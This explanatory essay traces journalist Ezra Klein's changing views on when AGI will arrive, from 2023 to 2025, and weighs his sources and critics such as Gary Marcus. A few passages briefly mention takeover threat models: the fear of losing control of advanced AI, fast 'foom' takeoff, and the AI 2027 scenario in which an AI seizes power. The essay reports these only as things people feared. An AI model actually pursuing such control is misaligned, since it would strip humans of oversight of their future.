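# Ezra Klein's move to expecting near-term AGI, 2023–2025

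## What did Klein think about AGI in 2023?

Ezra Klein is an American journalist who writes a column for the New York Times and hosts its interview podcast, *The Ezra Klein Show*. In 2023 he was already writing about AI with alarm, but he doubted that it would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. In March 2025, in an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, he told his listeners to expect AGI within a few years.

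Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Buchanan used that definition, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, called it reasonable but rejected the forecast that came with it. Others require a system to match or beat humans at any cognitive task, as in *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview. AI could meet the first definition years before the second, since the last few tasks may be the hardest.

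A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Takeoff is how fast AI ability grows once systems near or pass human level. Someone can expect AGI within three years but a slow takeoff, or the reverse.

Most of what Klein published on AI in 2023 was about its importance and speed. The beliefs that AI matters greatly and that it is moving dangerously fast are easy to confuse with the belief that AGI is near. Electricity mattered greatly but took decades to spread, and a technology can change faster than schools, courts and legislatures can adapt while falling well short of human ability. Evidence of importance or speed helps predict when AGI will arrive, but less than people tend to assume, because a company can double a model's exam scores one year and make little progress the next.

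### From January to May

Klein began 2023 by interviewing Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot, on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Klein wanted to "give voice to skepticism" amid the excitement, he wrote in the episode notes, published by The New York Times as *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution*. Mind Matters News, in *AI*, dates the interview to 6 January 2023.

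Klein found a lot of ChatGPT's output "surprisingly hollow, or maybe a little bit worse than that", a remark Marcus quoted back to him two years later. By "worse" he meant bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who knows the truth and avoids it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Klein feared that ChatGPT would make bullshit free to produce without making true or useful information any cheaper.

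Klein only partly accepted Marcus's case. Marcus called ChatGPT "the king of pastiche", a machine that puts pieces of text together with no model of the world behind them. Klein wondered whether people are so different. He said that if someone asked him about the Buddhist idea of emptiness, his answer would mostly be an average of things he had read and heard. Marcus also attacked scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power and data in training, and said it was "mysticism" to expect general intelligence from it. *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (Bownds 2023) reproduces both exchanges. Marcus's point about scaling was a claim about AGI, whereas Klein was complaining about the text the chatbot produced, and a person can find a chatbot of January 2023 hollow and still expect AGI by 2030. The interview is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Klein thought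 AGI was far off, although Marcus would later cite it as proof that Klein had changed.

By March Klein's tone was very different. In his March 12 column, *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023), he started from a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI is more profound than electricity or fire, and asked readers to consider for a few minutes that Pichai might be right. He wrote that the hardest thing to appreciate about AI is "the improvement curve". He compared the moment to the early weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded crazy.

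Klein gave no date for AGI in the column. The closest he came was writing that people could usually look 10 or 20 years ahead but that he no longer thought they could, which expresses uncertainty more than a forecast. He also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI, as saying that the time between AI having a large impact on the world and AI transforming it beyond recognition would be "years" rather than "decades". This is closer to a claim about takeoff than a timeline for AGI, since it leaves open when that period begins. Klein also allowed that developers might "hit a wall they do not expect", and asked what would happen if they didn't.

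Klein wrote that humanity had to adapt faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow the technology down, and that even both together might not be enough. This recommendation also did not depend on a date for AGI, since it follows if AI is outpacing institutions, whether or not AI ever reaches human level. Bownds (2023), in *Is the hype over A.I. justified?*, highlighted this passage and the lines after it, where Klein admits that entertaining such possibilities feels weird to him and that "Skepticism is more comfortable."

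Klein had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018 and made a habit of spending time with people who work on AI, and some of his alarm came from them. He cited a 2022 survey in which AI experts gave a median 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, with extinction or something similarly permanent as the result. Klein found the number "hard to fathom", and found it harder still to fathom that people who believed it kept building AI. He also wrote that nobody understands these systems and that perhaps nobody can. Bill Benzon, who quoted the column at length in New Savanna's *How do people reconcile the linguistic fluency of LLMs* (2023), agreed that nobody understands them now but argued that treating this ignorance as permanent breeds passivity. The objection is fair, and by the summer Klein was proposing to use the law to force companies to find out how their models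 work.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, two days after the column. On 19 March Klein recorded a solo commentary. In its notes, The New York Times' *My View on A.I*, he wrote that we were in a "potentially brief interregnum" before the pace of change became far faster than is safe for society. His language got no stronger in 2023. His warning was about the rate of change and what society can absorb, and it would also hold if AI transformed offices and elections without ever matching humans across the board.

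Two days later, Klein released an episode with Kelsey Piper, a Vox writer who had covered advanced AI for years. The Times titled it *A.I. is about to get much weirder. Here's what to watch for* (Klein, 2023). The notes on the show's page, *Freaked Out?* (The Ezra Klein Show), list GPT-4's exam results. It passed the bar exam in the 90th percentile, while its predecessor scored around the 10th. On the law school admission test, the result rose from the 40th percentile to the 88th, and GPT-4 beat 77 percent of test-takers on the theory paper for advanced sommeliers. Klein and Piper discussed whether to slow AI down, and Klein seemed fairly open to it.

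On 7 April, Klein answered listeners' questions, which were overwhelmingly about AI, in The New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). He doubted that AI would sharply raise productivity. He had mixed feelings about calls for a pause, and he worried less about rogue AI than about the incentives of the companies and countries building it. He said AI might eventually push people to stop treating paid work as the measure of a life, but over 25 to 150 years rather than two, five or ten (New Savanna, *Ezra Klein reflects on AI*, 2023). That estimate concerns how slowly a culture changes its values and shouldn't be read as an AGI timeline, but it suggests he didn't expect AI to transform the economy by 2027.

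In early May 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away. Expert guesses ranged from a few years to a few decades, according to Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. Klein's column at the end of the month instead explained why he doubted that AI would bring an economic boom. Large language models hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. This hardly matters for video games or children's shows, but it matters a lot for medical questions, where somebody has to check everything and the checking cancels out the gains. Klein wrote that the fields that need reliability are "the areas that matter most for economic growth".

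*To fulfill its promise, artificial intelligence needs to deepen human intelligence* (Bownds, 2023) also excerpts two further worries of Klein's. One was that a tool that produces hundreds of ideas in a second leaves someone to read them all, much as email and Slack sped up communication and then overwhelmed people with it. The other was that people who let a machine write the summary or first draft lose the thinking they would have done themselves. Only his point about reliability bears on AGI, because a system whose every medical answer needs a doctor to check it cannot yet do nearly every cognitive task a human can. Klein didn't draw that inference in the column, but it fits with what he told an interviewer a few weeks later.

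### The interview with Rob Wiblin

The interviewer was Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *What should I ask Ezra Klein about AI policy proposals?* (Wiblin, 2023), posted on 23 June, said the interview would take place the following week. The episode, *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI and what DC could do* (2023), came out on 24 July. It is the best single record of Klein's view that year, because Wiblin got him to say how his policy ideas depended on the pace of progress.

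Klein's clearest statement about when AGI might arrive came almost as an aside. In the transcript from 80,000 Hours, he says he still has "a fair amount of scepticism" that AGI, or the "super-capable" version its believers describe, will arrive "anytime soon". He gave no year or probability. He also didn't distinguish human-level AI from something far beyond it, though a person could doubt the second much more than the first. His statement therefore doesn't show how many years his timeline later shrank by, or how much of his doubt was about AGI in Buchanan's more modest sense.

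Klein was even less sure about takeoff, saying "I don't trust any view I hold about takeoff rates." He leaned towards "more modest takeoff scenarios" as generally more likely than a vertical one. He said people who worry about AI risk imagine a scenario called "foom", in which systems improve too quickly for anyone to keep up. Before accepting that, he wanted to see whether GPT-5 or Google's Gemini would be a big jump. He was "not totally convinced yet" that the next jump would be big, at least for large language models.

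This doubt shaped his advice. He told Wiblin that policy is "a lagging field" and does not stay ahead of exponential curves. Governments could do almost nothing in a vertical takeoff except hope for the best, but in a modest one they could build institutions that grow along with the danger. This reasoning contains two arguments. The first is that a modest takeoff is likelier. The second is that policy can accomplish much only in a modest takeoff, so it makes sense to plan for one even if you are unsure of the odds. The second argument holds up well for someone who distrusts his own forecasts, though the plan would help little if the takeoff turned out to be vertical.

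Klein wanted the government to have a place where something like 300 excellent, highly paid AI experts could advise, regulate and audit. He was "very much for" large public spending on research, a good part of it on safety and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. He disliked the label "Manhattan Project for AI safety" because he didn't think the public believed it needed one. But he thought a public research programme could start with broader aims and turn to safety later if it had to, while a government without one would be starting from nothing.

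Klein's view of auditing depended on how fast AI would progress. He said that having outsiders test models before release makes a great deal of sense unless "foom" is true, in which case we are "in a really weird place" with few good options. Even if progress was slower, he was far from convinced that the auditors he had met understood the models well enough, and he worried that a weak audit would serve as a seal of approval. His preferred way to slow companies down was to make them meet a standard before they could sell a product. He thought requiring interpretability could win politically, and it would have ruled out every major system of the day. He also favoured making the companies that build the underlying models more legally liable. He compared them to a microwave maker, which is liable if the microwave blows up but not if someone hits you with it.

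He was less enthusiastic about government licences for training large models and an international agency like the one for nuclear power. Both seem reasonable to people who think AI is becoming the most dangerous weapon in history. Klein expected Congress to see it as a lucrative consumer technology and to resist handing it to a few big firms. He added that the people who see it as a weapon might be right.

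The date of AGI mattered most directly to Klein's case for narrow systems, meaning AI that does one job very well. His favourite was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. People who expect AGI soon argue that once a general system can improve itself, it will outdo all the narrow ones and make the years spent on them look ridiculous. Anyone who doubts that AGI is close has little reason to accept this argument and should want many more narrow systems now. Klein thought the market was favouring chatbots because, unlike protein folding, they had an obvious route to profit. He suggested offering prizes, perhaps a billion dollars for an AI that solves a particular scientific problem.

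One reason Klein preferred narrow systems went back to January. He told Wiblin that chatbots are ideally suited to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. He had once asked one for a college application essay about a childhood car accident, and it wrote an amazing one, with martial arts and hospital work among other survivors, though none of it had happened. Unlike the argument about wasted years, this one would hold even if AGI were close.

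By the summer of 2023, Klein believed that AI mattered greatly and was moving dangerously fast. He doubted that AGI was near, though not firmly, and said he was watching for a big jump in the next generation of large language models.

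## What did Klein claim in March 2025, and on what evidence?

There is little record of Klein's AGI timelines in 2024. The main source is his interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Ezra Klein Show released it on 12 April 2024 as *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI had studied what happens when a model gets more data, and found that its abilities improved slowly at first and then rapidly. He believed that AI had now reached the rapid stage.

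Klein wrote in the New York Times notes to the episode that the people he talks to who build AI expect "scenarios that feel like far-off science fiction" in about two years. He didn't say whether he agreed. He asked what societies should do if Amodei was right, much as he had asked readers in 2023 to suppose that Sundar Pichai was right.

Klein's own view is clearer in a column of 12 January 2025, which Goldzimer (2025) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day under the title *‘Now Is the Time of Monsters’*. Most of it is about Trump, the climate and falling birth rates. In the part on AI, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Klein wrote that he had covered AI for years and never doubted "its eventual possibilities", but had not found a use for it in his daily routine. To him it was like an intern who needed supervision when he wanted insight. Over the previous six months the models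 had improved enough to change that, and he now used ChatGPT much as he used a search engine.

He also cited test results. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to compare the fluid intelligence of people and machines, the best AI score in mid-2024 was 5 percent. By the end of the year OpenAI's o3 had scored 88 percent. The jump is good evidence that these models can solve such puzzles, but weaker evidence about AGI, since most cognitive work isn't a puzzle with one right answer.

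On AGI itself, Klein again reported other people's views, saying that engineers in the labs believed they were getting closer. But he said for himself that he found it hard to shake the feeling that AI safety researchers, who had long warned that progress was speeding up, had been "largely right about the shape of what has come so far". People give more weight to predictions from a group they think has been right so far, and Klein did this seven weeks later.

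### The interview with Ben Buchanan

Buchanan served in the Biden White House for all four years, including as special adviser for AI and as a director on the National Security Council. He had been a Georgetown University professor and had written three books on AI, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*.

In his description of the New York Times episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein wrote that AGI "is arriving in just a couple of years". He added, "That's what people tell me". These people told him it would come during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In the conversation, Klein spoke of "a two- to three-year time frame", or March 2028 at the latest. Buchanan seems to have allowed more time. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought transformative AI, meaning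 AI that changes society profoundly, was likely before the end of the decade.

Klein's definition was also stricter than Buchanan's. He described a system that can "beat humans" at almost any cognitive task, but then hedged with "AGI — or something like AGI".

Read strictly, the description only reports what Klein had heard, but it is fair to call the forecast his own. Marcus quotes him addressing listeners who had been telling themselves that this wasn't coming: "I really think you need to question that." Klein also saw "a good chance" that AI would turn out to be what mattered most about the era, although he put no probability on AGI in any of these passages. The title is stronger than the evidence, since a former adviser's expectation of AGI does not show that the government knows it is coming.

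The two men spent most of the hour on policy. Keshwani's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* reproduces the YouTube chapter list, in which the chapter on AGI lasts just under two minutes and the one on the race with China about 22. Chapter marks are a rough guide, because speakers can return to a subject at any time, but these fit Marcus's complaint that Klein mostly proceeded from the assumption that AGI was near.

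Buchanan argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China because AGI would bring large economic, military and intelligence advantages. He had helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and he defended them as a good early step to buy time. Marcus objected that the policies in the interview rested almost entirely on AGI being near. Buchanan has a good reply in the case of the chip limits. He said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Officials had justified them on the grounds that China could use the same chips for nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

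They also discussed security, including how loosely people guarded AI at San Francisco house parties, and the use of AI by police and courts. Belshaw's *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away* quotes Buchanan's fear that unchecked AI in law enforcement could encroach on basic rights. They spent about nine minutes on how AI could be made to help workers. Klein thought it "slightly damning" that Biden's staff hadn't used Claude to write their memos.

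Klein lost patience over safety rules. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an excerpt on the forum LessWrong, he pointed out that the administration had kept nearly everything voluntary and had asked companies only to share safety data. He asked why, if the technology was so big, nobody could explain what to do about it apart from chip controls. Buchanan replied that a person can "draw the lines on the graph" and see it coming soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, and he called for "intellectual humility". Marcus took this as a gentle rebuke to Klein's certainty about timing, but Klein emailed him to suggest that Buchanan was talking about what to do. Buchanan's next sentence is about understanding a policy before adopting it, so Klein's reading is probably right.

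### The people who called him

Klein's evidence was mostly testimony. Over a couple of months, people who worked in AI labs, researchers who followed the labs and former White House officials had contacted him to say that AGI was close and the country wasn't ready.

The calls are real evidence because lab employees see models months before the public does, and if they had privately thought progress was stalling, Klein might have heard that instead. A good number of well-placed people believed in short timelines strongly enough to call a journalist, but the calls don't show how many others disagreed.

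The callers selected themselves, because someone who expects AGI in 2027 has an urgent reason to phone a New York Times columnist that someone who expects it in 2050 lacks. Klein could have corrected for this by seeking out researchers who hadn't called, and he would have found a wide spread of opinion. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers from the same small institute compare their forecasts for major milestones, which differ by factors of two or three.

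Some callers also had something to gain. Marcus argues that AI companies need people to believe AGI is imminent because their valuations are hard to justify otherwise. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harms of present systems, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations helped American companies to push ahead. These incentives don't prove that the callers were insincere. Saying "we're not ready" would be an odd choice for someone who only wanted to sell the product, although investors can also take it as a sign that the product is powerful.

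Klein's earlier work gives another reason for caution. In April 2024, the startling scenarios described by AI's builders were about two years away. In March 2025, AGI was "a couple of years" away. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the 2024 scenarios weren't necessarily AGI and the two years hadn't passed. But a forecast deserves less trust if the predicted event stays two years away as time passes.

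### A witness from outside the labs

Klein knew that listeners would distrust the labs, so he presented Buchanan as an independent source. He stressed in the episode's description that Buchanan was "not connected to an A.I. lab", and in the episode itself that the labs weren't paying him to say this.

If that was true, it removes one motive for exaggeration. But on 30 May 2025, less than three months after the episode, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Buchanan "has been working for Anthropic on safety and other issues". Buchanan disclosed the tie that autumn in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), which notes that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. Neither article gives a start date, so Klein's statement may have been true when he made it.

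The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later described an older and much looser connection between Buchanan and Anthropic. Before joining the White House, Buchanan worked at a Georgetown think tank that got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. Critics quoted in the article saw a conflict of interest. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. The newspaper also acknowledged that donors often fund people who already agree with them, which may well be the case here. Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic raised its first money, that computing power would decide the AI competition.

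Money is probably the lesser problem, because someone who isn't paid by a lab can still get his beliefs from one. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal for him was the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which gave mathematical support to the idea that more computing power makes better models. Amodei and others who went on to found Anthropic wrote that paper. Lab leaders also briefed the White House directly. According to the publisher's summary, *The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026) takes readers into rooms where AI chief executives "gave private warnings about their own creations". So the government, which Klein presented as a second source, was partly relying on the labs.

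Scaling laws also don't establish when AGI will arrive. The lines on Buchanan's graph show how quickly measured performance improves with computing power, but not what level of performance would count as AGI. People who agree about the slope can disagree about that level, and their predicted dates can differ by decades as a result.

Buchanan also had another kind of stake. He had spent four years on AI policy, and his work on chips would look farsighted if AGI came soon. According to Understanding AI, he was trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take transformative AI seriously. His testimony is best used as evidence of how officials thought about AI and what they had done to prepare, since he knew this first-hand.

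### Deep Research

Klein described a good recent experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. According to Marcus, this was the only reason Klein gave for his confidence beyond what people in industry and government had told him.

Klein was well qualified to judge a report written by AI. He had read research for a living for two decades, and he was hard to impress, having found chatbots hollow in 2023. If a tool could now produce a report he found useful, AI had improved since ChatGPT's first months.

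But writing reports is only one kind of work. AGI would also have to handle tasks that take weeks, depend on colleagues or require noticing that the question is wrong. And readers most want reports on subjects they don't know, where they are least able to catch errors.

A model's usefulness can also be a misleading guide to how fast it is improving. Suppose that checking a model's answer takes ten minutes and doing the work yourself takes nine. You won't use the model. If the checking time falls to eight minutes, you will use it every day, and the change will feel dramatic even though the model has improved only modestly. Klein went from no use to daily use in six months, which could reflect a huge gain in ability or a small one that made the model just good enough to save him time. He couldn't have known which from his habits alone, but the test scores in his January column suggest that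 the gain was large.

### What several witnesses are worth

How far should testimony like this move someone? The numbers below are an illustration and not Klein's reasoning.

Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive within three years, which is odds of 1 to 4. Five people then tell you that it will. You think each is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, so each statement doubles the odds. If the five reached their views independently, the odds double five times. That multiplies them by 32, to 8 to 1, and your belief rises to about 89 percent.

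If all five are repeating the same source, they count as one piece of evidence, so you double the odds only once, to 2 to 4. Your belief then rises to about 33 percent. It would rise to 50 percent if the five included two independent sources, and to about 67 percent if they included three.

If worried insiders would probably have called you even if AGI weren't near, their calls together should less than double the odds. If they were equally likely to call either way, your estimate should stay at 20 percent, however many people call.

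The people Klein relied on had much in common. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines "swept the AI world" in early 2025, after OpenAI released o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, expected timelines grew even longer than they had been before those models. When a whole community changes its mind together, its members are probably responding to the same few events and to one another. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes a similar "mind-meld" between Silicon Valley and national security officials, who had both come to believe that AGI is around the corner, that whoever gets there first will probably win, and that chips are America's main advantage.

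Klein's callers shared evidence, but they could still check one another's reading of o3, which helped to rule out a careless one. Their agreement wasn't independent proof from each of them that progress would continue at the same rate. Lab employees who had seen unreleased models did add some independent evidence. Two or three independent sources seems a generous count, which is enough to take AGI by 2028 very seriously but not enough to tell people that it is on its way.

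### Klein after the interview

On 7 March, three days after the episode came out, Klein recorded *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested laying people off as an early step. At the time, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was laying off federal workers, and some of its defenders called the layoffs preparation for AGI.

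Klein resisted, saying he wanted to see "a little bit of what this AI looks like" and decide what it was for before any mass firings. He said that in most cases AI wasn't yet good or flexible enough to build into the government's core systems. He mocked the hope that Sam Altman's vision of billion-dollar companies with three employees would work at the Social Security Administration in 2027.

He also expected AI to create work before it removed any. If AI produced many more promising drugs, the government would need more capacity to test them, including more laboratory animals and human volunteers. He was "pretty convinced" that AI would make drug candidates much more likely to succeed within five to ten years, partly through narrow systems such as AlphaFold, his favourite in 2023.

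Cowen asked whether Klein could support a foreign aid agency with 350 employees plus AGI. Klein answered with a hypothetical in which, "in 2028, we have something we're willing to call AGI". He said the AGI could work out where each dollar would do the most good, but somebody would still have to give people the vaccines.

This is consistent with the interview with Buchanan. A person can think AGI is likely by 2028 and still refuse to fire anyone in 2025, because firings do immediate damage and would be a mistake if AGI came late. Klein also admitted that he was being "squirrelly" because he disliked Musk's methods, so politics explains some of his caution. Still, he had pressed Buchanan to say what the government should do about AGI, and when Cowen made a concrete proposal, Klein asked for working systems first. He considered AGI likely enough to plan for, but not certain enough to justify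 putting the civil service at risk.

By the summer, Klein was more guarded about the forecast. *How ChatGPT Surprised Me* (Currier, 2025) dates Klein's column on OpenAI's GPT-5 to 24 August. In 2023, he had told Wiblin that he was waiting to see whether GPT-5 would be a big jump. In the Oman Observer's reprint of the column, *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025), he didn't dispute the common view that the model was only a small advance on the frontier. He thought it was less of a shock because OpenAI had released so many models in the meantime, but it felt like a leap to him.

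Klein was now paying more attention to diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, which can lag far behind its capabilities. He cited surveys in which two in three doctors and about eight in ten programmers used AI, and he was struck by how much of this use was unofficial. He described how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI, as it did on electricity. He contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in early 2026 and humanity loses control of its future by the end of 2027. Klein was "quite sceptical" of stories in which an AI reaches superintelligence without making any obvious mistakes in its bid for power. He still believed that AI would keep advancing, "though how far and how fast I don't pretend to know".

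## How did critics and listeners respond?

Marcus published the fullest reply on 5 March 2025, the day after the episode came out. He liked Klein and Buchanan, and he agreed that AGI would matter a lot once it existed. But he saw "almost zero chance" that it would arrive in the next two to three years.

Other critics followed within weeks. Some objected to the date, and some to Klein's evidence, which could be poor even if the date was right. Several thought that talk of AGI's arrival misdirects policy, no matter when AGI arrives.

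### The date

Marcus named four abilities that he thought AGI would need and existing models lacked. AGI should be able to apply an abstract rule to new cases, no matter how different they are from its training data. It should also reason reliably with abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without hallucinating, and understand sentences with complex grammar and meaning.

His clearest example was multiplication. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, failed at problems such as multiplying a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one. A child who has learnt long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough time. If a model succeeds with short numbers but fails with long ones, it probably hasn't learnt the rule.

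Marcus had listed the same four abilities in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and wrote that nobody had since found a principled way to supply any of them. He saw three possibilities. Researchers might solve everything almost overnight, they might solve some problems in two or three years and others much later, or AGI might be impossible. He thought the second was by far the most plausible. He compared the first to a Sydney Harris cartoon in which the equations on a blackboard depend on a miracle.

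Part of this argument relies on a higher standard for AGI than Buchanan's. His definition requires only human ability, and humans misremember things and get sums wrong. Marcus replied in a footnote that AGI shouldn't make arithmetic errors, and that a system this unreliable at arithmetic will be unreliable at everything else. But by Buchanan's definition, a model could qualify if it made mistakes about as often as a careful professional. Models might reach that level through many small improvements, without the principled solution Marcus was looking for.

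The argument also depends on how closely the four problems are related. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 40 percent chance of being solved within three years. If they were unrelated, the chance of solving all four would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent, which is close to "almost zero". If a single advance would solve all four, the chance would be 40 percent. This matters for Marcus because he has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules and, if it worked, would presumably help with several of the problems at once.

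Marcus accused Klein of "near-dogmatic certainty", but he was very certain himself, putting the chance of near-term AGI at "almost zero". When he summed up his argument, he wrote more cautiously that the problems "probably aren't all going to get solved so quickly". His evidence supports this weaker claim much better.

Many researchers shared his doubts about the method. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly five hundred of them by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published the same month as the episode. Of those surveyed, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, so someone could give that answer and still expect a new method to succeed by 2028. But the survey is good evidence that the people who called Klein were not typical of the field.

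### The evidence

Marcus complained that Klein and Buchanan had mostly assumed AGI was near and then discussed what to do about it. He listed evidence they never mentioned, much of it about scaling. The Wall Street Journal and Fortune had reported that OpenAI's Project Orion, which was supposed to become GPT-5, was late and disappointing. OpenAI seemed to have released it as GPT-4.5 instead, to mixed reviews and at a far higher price than competing models. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also disappointed people despite being 15 times the size of Grok 2. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the investor Marc Andreessen had suggested that scaling was bringing diminishing returns.

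This was a serious omission, because OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 less than a week before the episode, and a listener who relied on Klein would not have known that it had disappointed people. But GPT-4.5 tested one way to improve a model, which is to make it bigger and train it on more text. OpenAI had improved o3 mainly by training it to reason at length before answering, and in January Klein had cited its jump on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Marcus left out those scores and quoted Colin Fraser, who had found that o3 "failed miserably" on anything he could verify, in tests that Marcus admitted were adversarial. Two other items on Marcus's list, the price of GPT-4.5 and Nadella's admission that AI had barely affected GDP, are about cost and adoption and have little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

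Klein's praise for Deep Research drew a more specific objection. He had asked the tool for a report on the tension between the constitutional system James Madison helped to design and today's polarised national parties. He said that within minutes it produced work at least as good as the median of what his teams could produce in days. Max Read, a journalist who writes a technology newsletter, thought the format partly explained why the report seemed so impressive. In *The AI backlash backlash*, he quoted Arvind Narayanan's warning that people were "wowed by the 'report' format" and underestimated how hard it is to check ten pages of facts. Narayanan thought people had made the same mistake with the first chatbots, when fluent conversation hid their limits.

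This is a fair warning for most users but a weaker one for Klein, who had published a book on American polarisation in 2020 and was well placed to notice a bad report on it. The choice of subject is a bigger problem. A reader who commented under Read's essay pointed out that Wikipedia already has long summaries of Madison. A tool that does well on a subject thousands of people have written about may do much worse on one that requires new research. Read also noticed that Klein's example was about AI replacing people who work for him, not Klein himself, and wrote that AI "has a way of making people think like bosses".

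Read also distrusted the testimony, writing that insiders had been whispering about AGI for years and that even the smartest of them had little credibility on timelines. Benjamin Riley, who has written a guide to AI's critics, wrote in his review of the episode, which Marcus quotes, that people had been making "delusional, overconfident predictions" since AI began. That record is a good reason to start from a low probability but not to stay there, because the insiders of 2025 could point to systems that passed bar exams and wrote usable code, which those of 1965 could not. Read granted that the models had become much more reliable since 2022 and that many people with no stake in AI now found them useful.

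Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, took a gentler view of Klein's sources in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*. He believed that they were sincere and that some of their claims were based on impressive laboratory results. But "the sheer convenience" of the prediction bothered him. The Trump administration was dismantling much of the government, measles was spreading, the climate goals were slipping out of reach, and AGI would supposedly arrive just in time to rescue everyone. He suspected that some people believed AGI was coming soon because they could see no other way out, and he used the same joke about a miracle as Marcus.

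Karpf's suspicion fits some people in the industry well. He quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said he would rather bet on AI solving the climate problem than constrain AI. The suspicion fits the people who called Klein less well. They warned him that AGI was close and the country wasn't ready for it, which isn't how people usually describe a rescue they are inventing.

### How Marcus read Klein

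Marcus wrote that he missed "the old Ezra", who in January 2023 had found chatbots hollow and compared their output to bullshit. He called Klein perhaps the only major pundit who, until recently, hadn't seemed to believe that AGI was imminent. Marcus was right about the timing, since Klein told Wiblin in the summer of 2023 that he doubted AGI would come soon. But Klein was already alarmed by the speed of AI when he wrote *This Changes Everything*, two months after interviewing Marcus, so the January interview alone makes his change look much larger than it was.

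Marcus also quoted Klein as claiming that AI, which might transform the world more than any earlier invention, would arrive within "a two- to three-year time frame". He left out the sentence's opening words, "You start the conversation about how", which makes the line sound like a flat prediction. In the episode, Klein was complaining that in a typical conversation about AI policy, somebody announces that AGI is nearly here, everyone agrees that this is a big deal, and then "things get a little hazy".

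The cut has little bearing on what Klein believed, because elsewhere in the episode he told listeners to question any belief that AGI wasn't coming. It matters more for Buchanan's call for "intellectual humility", which responded to the complaint about haziness, not to a prediction. Klein emailed Marcus about this, and Marcus then updated his post to say that Klein "may well be right" but that people should take the point about humility more broadly anyway.

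Klein had the stronger argument in this exchange. Marcus also praised Buchanan for later declining to say that he knew "what the answer is going to be in 2027", but Buchanan was talking about decisions the Trump administration would have to make. Marcus's broader advice is still good, since a forecaster who relies mostly on other people's word should be somewhat humble about the date.

### Planning for AGI

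Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, came closest to defending Klein. In a post on X about the episode, he urged leaders and policymakers to consider AGI "a real possibility in the near future". Marcus, who quotes the phrase, replied that they already did. He named Buchanan, Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, and added that the British and American governments had set up research centres largely on that premise. He thought policymakers were neglecting the scenario in which AGI is not near.

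Both men could be right. Powerful people talked a great deal about near-term AGI, but when Klein pressed Buchanan for a plan, Buchanan offered little beyond chip controls and a safety institute. Mollick's advice also applies even if the probability of near-term AGI is modest. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2028 should plan for that possibility and for the more likely one that AGI doesn't arrive by then.

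It is harder to say what the plan should contain. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who used to work for Klein, asked in Understanding AI what it would mean for policymakers to take AGI seriously, and wrote in his headline that nobody knows what to do about it. Klein had put much the same question to Buchanan. Marcus's partial answer was to fund research. If large language models turned out to be the wrong path, the United States would have spent heavily on chips and data centres while cutting the research that might lead to the right one. He was disappointed that research got almost no mention in the episode. Funding other approaches is a sensible hedge, because it costs little next to the half a trillion dollars he says has gone into AI, and the money would be wasted only if the present approach succeeded quickly.

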